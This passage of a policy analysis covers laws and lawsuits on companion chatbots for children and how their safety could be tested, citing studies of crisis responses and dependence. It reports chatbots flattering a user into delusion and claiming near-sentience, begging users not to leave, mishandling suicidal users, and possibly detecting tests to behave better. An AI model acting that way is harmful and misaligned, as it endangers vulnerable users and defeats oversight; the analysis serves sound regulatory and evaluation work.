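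Role play creates another problem, because the law has no express exception for fiction. If a child asks a chatbot to play a frightened sailor on Magellan's ship, the chatbot will naturally claim, in character, to be human and capable of fear. Few prosecutors would bring a case over this. But a company can't easily write itself a general exception for fiction, because the companion character in the invented case is fictional too.

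A list also leaves out whatever its drafters didn't think of. A character could avoid all 14 behaviors and still become the only one a child talks to, by being patient, interesting and available for two hours every evening. The law's limit on hours helps, but nothing on the list describes such conversations as a harm.

### When a child may be in danger

Adam's Law requires a company to refer children to crisis services, and to do more if it determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is "credible and imminent". It must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as long as this wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A company that always chooses the crisis line never has to notify a parent at this stage, although Lecher reports that companies will have to.

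The duty to tell a parent is stricter when the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The company must then notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records could be vital in a lawsuit, and without this requirement families would depend on the company's ordinary deletion policy.

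These statutes don't settle how the chatbot should respond to the teenager's ambiguous message. A company could reasonably conclude that "I no longer want to be here" isn't a credible and imminent threat, show the crisis line as SB 243 requires, and let the character continue. Under Adam's Law, the character must at least not talk the teenager out of calling. The legislature has ruled out several bad replies, and a statute probably shouldn't go further, because the right reply depends so much on the particular child.

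### The duty of care inside the list

Adam's Law also contains something very close to a duty of care. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risk of "covered harm" to children and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identifies. Covered harms include foreseeable physical or financial harm, and psychological or emotional harm that is severe and foreseeable "to a reasonable child".

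The legislature evidently thought that 14 named behaviors were not enough. This provision can apply to a harm that isn't on the list, such as a child's gradual withdrawal from friends, if it is severe. The words "severe" and "reasonable child" also address one of the Ninth Circuit's complaints about California's design code, which could have made a company liable because one unusual child reacted badly. As a result, however, a company may owe less to unusually vulnerable children, who are the most likely to be hurt.

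Redrafting may not remove the other constitutional problem. An assessment of whether a chatbot's conversations could cause severe emotional harm seems similar to the risk reports the same court blocked, and the ban on expressing romantic interest regulates what the chatbot says.

### Penalties, lawsuits and audits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the amounts in the design code. A negligent failure affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost a company $50 million.

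Families get a narrower right to sue than under SB 243. They can recover actual damages, with no guaranteed minimum of $1,000. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". A child whose app ignored the one-hour limit all summer, and who ended up tired and behind at school, would probably have no claim. Enforcement of the numerical rules will depend mostly on prosecutors.

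Large companies must have an independent child-safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before releasing their first chatbot if that is later, and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups an expensive process, but it also covers most companies that make only companion chatbots. OpenAI will need an audit years before a small companion app used by lonely teenagers does.

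A company can avoid nearly all of these obligations by excluding children, though it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. For a small firm facing risk assessments, parental controls and per-child penalties, exclusion may be by far the cheapest way to comply.

### Which requirements are really rules

The table sorts the main requirements in the California and New York laws by what they ask of a company.

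| Requirement | Main examples | Rule or hidden standard |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York: notice at the start and every three hours. SB 243: notice if a "reasonable person" would be misled | New York's is a rule, SB 243's a standard |
| Time limits | SB 243: break reminder every three hours. Adam's Law: one hour a session, two hours a day | Rules |
| Crisis response | SB 243: referral to a crisis line. New York: "reasonable efforts" to detect distress. Adam's Law: parent or crisis line if a threat is "credible and imminent" | A rule about what to show, a standard about when |
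| Forbidden content | SB 243 and Adam's Law: "reasonable measures" against sexual content. Adam's Law: the same for encouraging self-harm | Hidden standards |
| Forbidden relational conduct | Adam's Law: "reasonable measures" against romance, flattery and discouraging breaks | Hidden standards, some with clear targets |
| Process or reporting | SB 243: yearly count of referrals. Adam's Law: risk assessments and audits | Rules about producing documents, standards about what is good enough |

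The true rules all concern parts of the product that ordinary software controls. A timer can end every session after exactly an hour, and a switch can turn off notifications for every child. Nobody can control a language model's replies in that way. A company can instruct and train its model not to express romantic interest and check the replies with a second program, and the model may still express it to a user in one conversation in 50,000.

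An absolute ban on such a reply would therefore put every provider in violation, so legislators require only "reasonable measures" to prevent it. But naming the behavior was supposed to remove uncertainty, and under this wording a company knows what to prevent but not whether one failure in 50,000 is acceptable. A regulator could resolve this by publishing a test and a maximum failure rate. Neither California statute includes a test or a maximum rate.

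### A stricter way to draft

California nearly adopted a much stricter approach. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would originally have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children. Legislators narrowed the bill, and the final version, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it the same week he signed SB 243, warning that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on children using these chatbots.

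His concern was justified, at least if courts had read the words literally. A language model that encourages self-harm once in ten million conversations is still capable of it, and after one incident another is foreseeable. AB 1064 would have moved the burden to the company, which has the best information about its own product. Supporters could reasonably ask why a firm should sell children a product it can't make safe. But the bill would have treated careful and careless providers alike unless courts had read some tolerance into "foreseeably", which would have required them to judge what was reasonable again.

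Adam's Law, which Bauer-Kahan co-authored, keeps much of AB 1064's list of harms but replaces the test of whether a chatbot is capable of causing them with a test of effort to prevent them. This is the better compromise for general-purpose assistants, because a ban would also take away the homework help children get from them.

The case for a flat ban is stronger where the product has few other uses. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) contains another of the September laws, which prohibits making or selling toys with companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. It covers physical products meant for play by children under 16. A toy maker must either leave the chatbot out or make it too limited to count as a companion, so it doesn't need to assess risks, measure failure rates or decide what is reasonable. The ban will also keep some harmless and possibly delightful toys off the shelves, but legislators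 will have to reconsider it when it expires, by which time they will know more.

### China and Australia

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has also combined exact rules with broad prohibitions. Its December 2025 draft measures on human-like interactive AI required a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use. When a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. No American statute described here requires a human to join the conversation. But the Chinese requirement applied only when the user was explicit, and the 15-year-old's message is not explicit.

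The Chinese draft prohibited providers from designing a service with the goal of replacing users' social contact or inducing dependence. An official with access to internal documents might be able to prove such a goal, but a company can create dependence without aiming for it. A more practical provision, which an auditor could check in an afternoon, required the service to stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

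Australia is likely to replace its specific requirements for chatbot developers with a broader duty, while California is adding to its own list of requirements. In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots and took effect in March 2026. They require services to keep children away from sexually explicit material and content promoting self-harm, using age assurance where the risk is high. Like Britain's plan to restrict sexually explicit chatbot functions for children, the codes focus more on content and access than on how a chatbot behaves in a relationship with a user. The new duty of care is due to replace them.

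## Testing whether a chatbot complies

*California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Adam's Law as a move away from safety policies that companies merely publish. But before anyone can audit a chatbot, someone has to turn "reasonable measures" into test conversations that it either passes or fails.

### From a duty to a pass mark

The invented 15-year-old, who tells a companion character that they no longer want to be here, shows the decisions this takes.

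1. Choose a harm. "Emotional safety" is too broad to test, but missing a child's hint of suicidal thoughts is narrow enough.
2. Write scenarios. In one, the teenager means suicide. In another, they mean their school, so that testers can see whether the chatbot tries to find out which it is.
3. Simulate the user over many turns. A fixed script gives every chatbot identical messages. A second language model playing the teenager can react to the replies, but then no two conversations are the same.
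4. Define acceptable replies. Asking what "here" means might pass, and so might showing a helpline, while carrying on flirting would fail.
5. Grade the replies. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model and check a sample of its grades by hand.
6. Set a tolerated failure rate.

Researchers can supply evidence for the last step, but they can't settle it by experiment, because it means deciding how much harm to accept.

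A strict limit on failures also takes a lot of testing to verify. If a chatbot completes n conversations without failing, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Software can easily run that many, but grading errors can then outnumber real failures. If the chatbot fails one conversation in 1,000, a grader that wrongly fails one good conversation in 100 would report about ten false failures for every real one.

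### Hints scattered through an ordinary conversation

Many tests of crisis replies state the danger plainly in a single message. Peart, Hafner and Rocher examined what happens when a user reveals it gradually in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (November 2026). They worked with three mental health support workers from a London community service and wrote a script of everyday requests, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of trouble. In the depression version, the user mentions social withdrawal, poor concentration, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep. Other versions covered psychosis and domestic abuse. All three versions came in three strengths, making nine scenarios.

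In some conversations, the user sent all five signs together in the 21st message. In others, the user mentioned one sign in passing every five messages, with the last in the 21st. The researchers graded only the reply to the 21st message, when the model had received the same five signs in both cases.

Two of the support workers rated how strong a reply each scenario called for, on a five-step scale from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower of the two ratings in the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies. One researcher graded 80 of them separately, and the two sets of grades agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

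The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least suggested getting support, and the percentage that met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Suggested support, signs together | Suggested support, signs scattered | Met standard, signs together | Met standard, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 87 |
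| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 91 | 68 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 71 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 31 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100 | 68 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 57 | 26 | 4 |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were scattered, but four of the models almost stopped meeting those expectations. The pass mark matters just as much. The same GPT-5.5 replies pass in 71 percent of the conversations with scattered signs if a gentle suggestion is enough, but in only 3 percent if they have to satisfy the support workers.

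*TherapyProbe* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three chatbots that had passed direct crisis tests. All three failed when simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. Peart and colleagues point out that the crisis duties in California's and New York's companion laws don't cover distress that emerges this gradually.

The results apply to the underlying models, tested without the hidden instructions, safety filters and memory that companies add to their apps, so a company could fairly object that its finished product does better. The scripted user also never responds to concern. If a model asks how they are, they reply with another question about dinner. The conversation is 21 messages long, which is short for someone who talks to a chatbot every night. Anthropic makes both the grader and the two best performers, but the check by hand makes it unlikely that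 favoritism explains so large a gap.

The standard is also only a minimum. A chatbot that asked every user whether they were safe, even those who only wanted a recipe, would score 100 percent, so a regulator would need a second test for false alarms.

### Companion apps in a suicidal crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the products people actually use. All but one of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, so their October study probably resembles a test a regulator would run. They compared Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader) with Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

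A language model played six invented people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages of a crisis, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and the other with explicit planning of suicide. The researchers kept ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of person, stage and chatbot, for a total of 960, or 120 with each chatbot character or assistant. GPT-5.4 then graded every turn for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs or describing methods, and seven kinds of protective behavior.

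Replika behaved harmfully at least five times in 76.7 percent of its conversations, and the Character.AI characters did so in 85 to 92.5 percent. Grok, a general-purpose assistant, was about as bad at 82.5 percent. The rate was 35.8 percent for Gemini, 16.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. If a single harmful act counts as a failure, even Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 46.7 percent of its conversations, so a regulator that tolerated no harmful acts would have to ban all of these chatbots.

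As the danger to the user became clearer, some chatbots behaved more safely and others behaved worse. When the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate of repeated harm fell from 23.3 to 10 percent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 percent. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful acts per conversation to 18. Grok recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, so an auditor who checked only for recognition would usually have passed it despite its harmful responses.

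This comparison is between two levels of severity, and even the less severe one involves suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't show how companion apps handle scattered hints like the ones Peart and colleagues used. It also provides little evidence about long relationships. The researchers used 20-turn conversations because most of their pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about the 15th turn, and they leave dependence that builds gradually to future work.

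Six experts reviewed the grader's definitions but not its grades, and two disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care". Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one grader may introduce bias, and that the apparent effect of explicit planning may partly reflect how the grader responds to explicit language. The invented users all live in Singapore, and some speak Singlish, which may affect models trained mostly on American or European text. Still, the gap between the companion apps and the best assistants is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

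### What an inspector can find by hand

Testers can check some requirements without simulated users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, May 2026) reports an inspection of five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For each app, a researcher followed a script that involved creating an account, trying the free features, buying a subscription and cancelling it. The researcher also returned after absences of 4 and 25 hours to see what the app had sent. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of the main stages and compared their annotations.

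The 575 annotations include 276 manipulative design patterns and 171 cases of an app making its character seem human. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. When the tester said they were leaving, Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. An inspector enforcing the Adam's Law item on discouraging breaks could find an example like this using only a phone.

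One such message proves that the character can beg, but not how often it does. The researchers sent only a few messages to each character, and Rauh and colleagues accept that short sessions can't reveal behavior that emerges later. They didn't test replies to a crisis, so their results don't show how the characters respond to explicit or indirect signs of risk. The apps may also have changed since the inspection in November 2025.

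### How small failure rates add up

Even 20 turns is short for a companion app, and a small chance of failure in each reply adds up over a long conversation. Suppose that each reply is acceptable 99.9 percent of the time and that errors are independent, so one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that all 300 replies in a conversation are acceptable is then 0.999^300, or about 74 percent, which leaves about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. In a 20-reply test, that chance would be only about 2 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent over 300 replies, the company would have to limit failures to about one reply in 30,000.

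A chatbot's errors within a conversation are not independent, because it reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. If it has treated a teenager's despair as part of the story once, it may be more likely to do so again. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and found that one wrong answer made a later wrong answer 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely.

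*TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe replies 26 percent of the time at the first turn, 63 percent at the second and 53 percent at the third. If unsafe replies had occurred independently at each turn, about 87 percent of the conversations would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 71.6 percent, because unsafe replies tended to occur in the same conversations.

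So if the true average is 99.9 percent, 26 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of 300-reply conversations that contain a failure. But bunching can concentrate the harm on a few users. Suppose a chatbot never fails 99 users out of 100, and fails the other one in every tenth reply. Its average is still 99.9 percent, and only about 1 percent of its 300-reply conversations contain a failure, but each of those contains about 30. If the hundredth user is suicidal, this chatbot is much worse than the simple calculation suggests.

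The average failure rate may also rise as a conversation continues. Munnangi and Savage found that wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn, and Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If a chatbot's failure rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percent after the first 100 replies, the chance of at least one failure in 300 replies would be 67 percent, even if errors were independent. But *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found no significant drop in one safety system's performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18.

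An auditor therefore has to run long conversations and count the failures, since extrapolating from short ones could overestimate or underestimate the number. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) also recommends recording how long a chatbot runs before it first oversteps. A company could use that record to end sessions before its chatbot tends to overstep. It is harder to grade whether a chatbot responded soon enough. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, clinicians who agreed that a conversation contained risk agreed on the turn where the risk began only 61.3 percent of the time.

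### Emotional dependence

Dependence is harder to test than a reply to a suicidal message, which can be plainly wrong, because dependence develops over months of use. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that overreliance on AI in decision-making usually means accepting a wrong answer, but emotional support has no wrong answer of that kind. A limit based on quantity would therefore mean deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much. They looked instead for signs that reliance had become compulsive or exclusive, or had reduced the user's autonomy.

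One study examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role play. Annotators found at least one of 14 behaviors related to overreliance in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5 percent. If a regulator treated any such behavior as a failure, it would flag six times as many conversations as showed harm. Waiting for visible harm, however, would miss people who had stopped seeing their friends and never mentioned it. The data also provide little evidence about long relationships, since half of the dated chat histories covered less than about three hours.

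Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether software could detect these behaviors, and it did reasonably well on 12 of the 14. It never detected the other two, which were users saying they didn't need to talk to anyone else and users compulsively returning to the chatbot. The annotators had found only six instances of the two combined, so the software had very little to learn from. But these two behaviors are the closest of the 14 to the dependence described in Kate Chaney's amendment in Australia.

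Teenagers describe benefits and harms together. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17. One user tried different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and another practised romantic conversations before telling a crush how they felt. Others gave up sleep and schoolwork, or had a panic attack when the site went down. One did well in several difficult classes while thinking about the chatbot throughout, so a test based on school grades would not have detected a problem.

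These users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another, who had used an app to manage their mental health, lost access to it because of their age. A measure that counted only hours of use wouldn't distinguish the user who was practising for a real conversation from the user who was avoiding one.

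The study can't show how common attachment and distress are, because the researchers searched for posts about them. They also used software to infer the posters' ages. When they checked 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of the software's "teenage" labels were correct, but it had missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

A rule that covered only romantic companions, such as a ban on declarations of love, might miss a good deal of dependence. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on 248,830 Reddit posts and found that users more often described disruption to their lives when the companion acted as a coach or guardian than when it acted as a romantic partner. These findings are inferred from what people chose to post.

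Questionnaires differ in what they measure. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less human contact, and its scale includes whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures whether the AI plays an indispensable role in the user's emotional life. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) discusses a scale that covers feeling anxious or upset when chatbots are unavailable. A contented user with a busy social life might score high on pride and low on anxiety, so a regulator would have to choose a scale before interpreting the score.

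*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests a definition of harm that avoids some of this difficulty. People are harmed if they are worse off than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A regulator could use the second comparison by having a company assign adult volunteers at random to two versions of a character, one that pleads when they leave and one that says goodnight. After three months, the company would compare how well the two groups slept, how often they saw friends, and how easily they could stop using the character. This could show whether pleading increases dependence without anyone having to decide how much dependence is too much. The experiment would be hard to justify on children, though, and they are the users these laws are mainly meant to protect.

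Until such evidence exists, auditors can at least test how a character behaves. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions show no jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. Auditors can check this by saying goodbye a few thousand times and looking for these reactions in the replies.

### Who should set the pass mark

Companies currently set many of their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27 to 93 percent, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. Campaigners also set tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published under the advocacy group Common Sense Media in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised, so the overall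 rating depends on how much weight the institute gave to ChatGPT's failures.

Ambrose would prefer industry standards, which could draw on companies' knowledge of their own products but would also let them negotiate how much failure to allow. Professions could also set standards. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) suggests that the legal profession could set them for evaluating and certifying chatbots that give legal advice, and bases its own test on court opinions. Mental health has no equivalent body of rulings. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they prioritized safety, engagement and cultural context differently.

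It is probably best for practitioners to define acceptable replies and for a regulator to set the maximum failure rate. Support workers know what a worried professional would say to someone who has stopped eating. But they have no special authority to decide how many missed warnings the public should accept in return for fewer interruptions, and a regulator is at least accountable for that choice. The benchmark power in Australia's September draft would have let the eSafety Commissioner set that rate.

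The pass rate she chose would also determine which products could stay on sale. If she required 90 percent on the scattered-signs test, all six models would fail. At 80 percent, only Claude Opus 5 would pass. She could reasonably set much stricter limits on some failures than on others, allowing almost no replies that describe a method of suicide while tolerating some missed hints until the technology improves.

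### Why a certificate goes out of date

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and earlier test results may then no longer apply. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps change without public version numbers, so an outsider may not know that a certificate no longer covers the current product. An update meant to improve safety can also reduce it. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its Teen mode in August 2026 and found that some protections had become weaker. Its testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts.

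Adam's Law partly deals with this by requiring a new risk assessment before a substantial change, but the independent audits are two years apart. An auditor could keep a fixed set of conversations and rerun it after every update, which would take little effort once the set existed. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* uses its benchmark in much the same way to detect changes in chatbots over time.

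If regulators repeat the same test, companies can train their models on its scenarios. A model may also detect that it is being tested and respond more carefully than it would to a real user. The scripted user who ignores every expression of concern and asks about pasta is fairly easy to recognise as a test. Regulators can reduce both problems by keeping some scenarios secret, rewriting them often, and testing through ordinary accounts on the public app, as Liao and colleagues did.

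Regulators could also compare the test results with real conversations, which companies can't prepare for as they can for a test. Nguyen and colleagues obtained such conversations only because 167 of the 303 adults in an earlier survey agreed to share theirs. A regulator would find it much harder to collect them from 15-year-olds, who might have to ask a parent's permission to share what they had told only a chatbot.

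## What regulators have investigated, alleged and ordered

Regulators have acted against chatbot companies without an agreed threshold for acceptable chatbot behavior, mostly under general laws on data protection, online safety and consumer fraud. Their cases show what officials object to, but few have produced findings, and a complaint gives only one side's account.

### Orders and questions from regulators

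In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. It was concerned that the app had no working age check, that Luka had no valid legal basis for using children's data, and that some replies were unsuitable for children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and hadn't checked ages even though it claimed to exclude minors.

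Concern about Replika's replies helped prompt the case, but Luka was fined for failures in data handling and age checks. It could have corrected all of them without changing Replika's conversations with adults.

Ofcom's two best-known chatbot cases also do not address how a companion should talk. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and sharing them on the network. That investigation was still open in February. Early in 2026 Ofcom also began investigating Novi, the company behind the companion site Joi.com, over whether its age checks kept children away from pornography. Opening an investigation is not a finding against either company. Even if Ofcom proved every suspicion, developers would not learn what a character may say to a lonely 15-year-old,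 because the cases concern illegal images and age checks.

Other regulators have started by asking questions. In October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children. She published a report on companion services in March 2026. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

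A company has to answer such questions, but it doesn't have to change its chatbot's replies. Still, a company that can't explain how it tests its characters now knows that a regulator may ask.

### What Florida alleges against OpenAI

American states have gone further and sued. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, largely under the state's consumer protection law. It alleges that the company presented its characters as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The state is seeking money and a change in the company's practices.

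On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the suit. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception and the unlawful collection of young children's data. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which in Florida covers harm to public health and annoyance to the community. Florida prosecutors had separately opened a criminal investigation after reading the chats of a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's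 Office).

The civil complaint is most useful to a developer where it attacks particular features of ChatGPT.

| Feature | What Florida alleges | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It is on by default, and makes a simulated connection feel personal | Whether memory is acceptable if the user turns it on |
| Flattery | ChatGPT avoids saying no and endorses falsehoods to keep people talking | How much agreement is too much |
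| Human-like persona | It uses "I" and emotional language, and presents itself as a friend | Whether any first-person speech is allowed |
| Prompts to continue | It suggests further topics, which produces training data and sells subscriptions | When a follow-up question is simply helpful |
| Open access for children | The free version doesn't check ages, and the paid version only asks | Which method of checking would be good enough |

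Florida treats the persona as both unfair and deceptive. The deception count covers first-person pronouns, emotive language and "other anthropomorphic features". Taken literally, the count would make it deceptive for a chatbot to write "I can help with that", as almost every chatbot on the market does. Adam's Law sets a much better standard for children by targeting chatbots' claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion.

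Florida describes the case of Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school and came to believe, over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. ChatGPT allegedly assured him that it wasn't role-playing, told him it was nearing sentience, and said he would need a paid subscription to work the theory out fully. A court could easily find those statements misleading without ruling on the chatbot's use of the word "I".

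The evidence on flattery varies in strength. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. This is strong evidence, but only about one man's conversations. Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is much weaker evidence, because "yes" is the honest answer to many of the requests people make of an assistant.

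The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a Drexel University study to show that teenagers become unhealthily attached to "AI such as ChatGPT", but the study's title refers to companion chatbots rather than ChatGPT. The office also cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier after four weeks, but lonely people may have used it more.

### Four legal theories and what each would teach

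Florida's theory is that a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, if its dangers outweigh its benefits, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The alternative-design test could give developers a lot of guidance, because someone has to describe the better design. But Florida's main suggestion is that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint". An engineer can quickly remove memory but can only reduce flattery, and Florida doesn't specify how far. Florida also suggests that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists about safety testing, which is something a company could do.

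The unfairness counts are even vaguer. A practice is unfair in Florida if it goes against settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. Florida applies this test to features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". A companion character that begs a teenager not to log off would surely qualify, but a developer cannot tell whether a character that a teenager simply enjoys talking to for three hours would too.

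Florida's claim that ChatGPT is unconscionable rests partly on ChatGPT's take-it-or-leave-it terms of use. Nearly every consumer app has such terms, so a ruling on them would give little guidance on how a chatbot should behave.

Deception is the clearest theory of liability for a developer, because the company chose the words at issue. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and Florida alleges that it isn't safe for them. A developer can avoid liability for deception by promising only what it has measured, but it can also do so by measuring and promising nothing, which wouldn't make its users any safer.

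The most precise part of the complaint concerns children's data. A federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires companies that knowingly collect information from children under 13 to notify their parents and obtain consent. Florida argues that breaking this law is also an unfair practice under state law, though it isn't suing under the federal law itself. A developer could follow this part of the complaint almost line by line, but that wouldn't help the 15-year-old in the invented case, who is too old to be covered.

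The rule also depends on a company's actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Florida infers that knowledge partly from widespread press coverage of children using chatbots. If a court rejects the inference, a company would be better off not asking about age, as under SB 243.

### The suits of October and November

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the technology newsletter Platformer, names them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office lists its suit in *Archived News*, and the Arizona Attorney General's Office announced its own in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. *OpenAI faces suits for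 harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) quotes news releases from the attorneys general of Iowa and West Virginia. Press reports confirm the other four suits, by Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas and Montana.

The suits rest mainly on consumer protection law. Iowa is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act, Kansas under its Consumer Protection Act, and Nebraska under two consumer statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Nebraska's design code claim matters most here because it could lead a court to decide how such a code applies to a chatbot. Nebraska accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable and feign human compassion", according to *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of the state's announcement published by the local radio station KVSH.

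Arizona makes one of the most specific allegations about conversations. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). An auditor could test for this in an ordinary set of conversations, and a developer could train against it. Iowa's complaint is less about the conversations themselves. It accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict use by minors, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026).

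West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, went too far in claiming that there are "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide or self-harm. Liao and colleagues found repeated harm in about one in six of GPT-5.5's crisis conversations, which is troubling but isn't what a chatbot with no safeguards would produce. OpenAI replied to the suits that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that "no system can be perfect".

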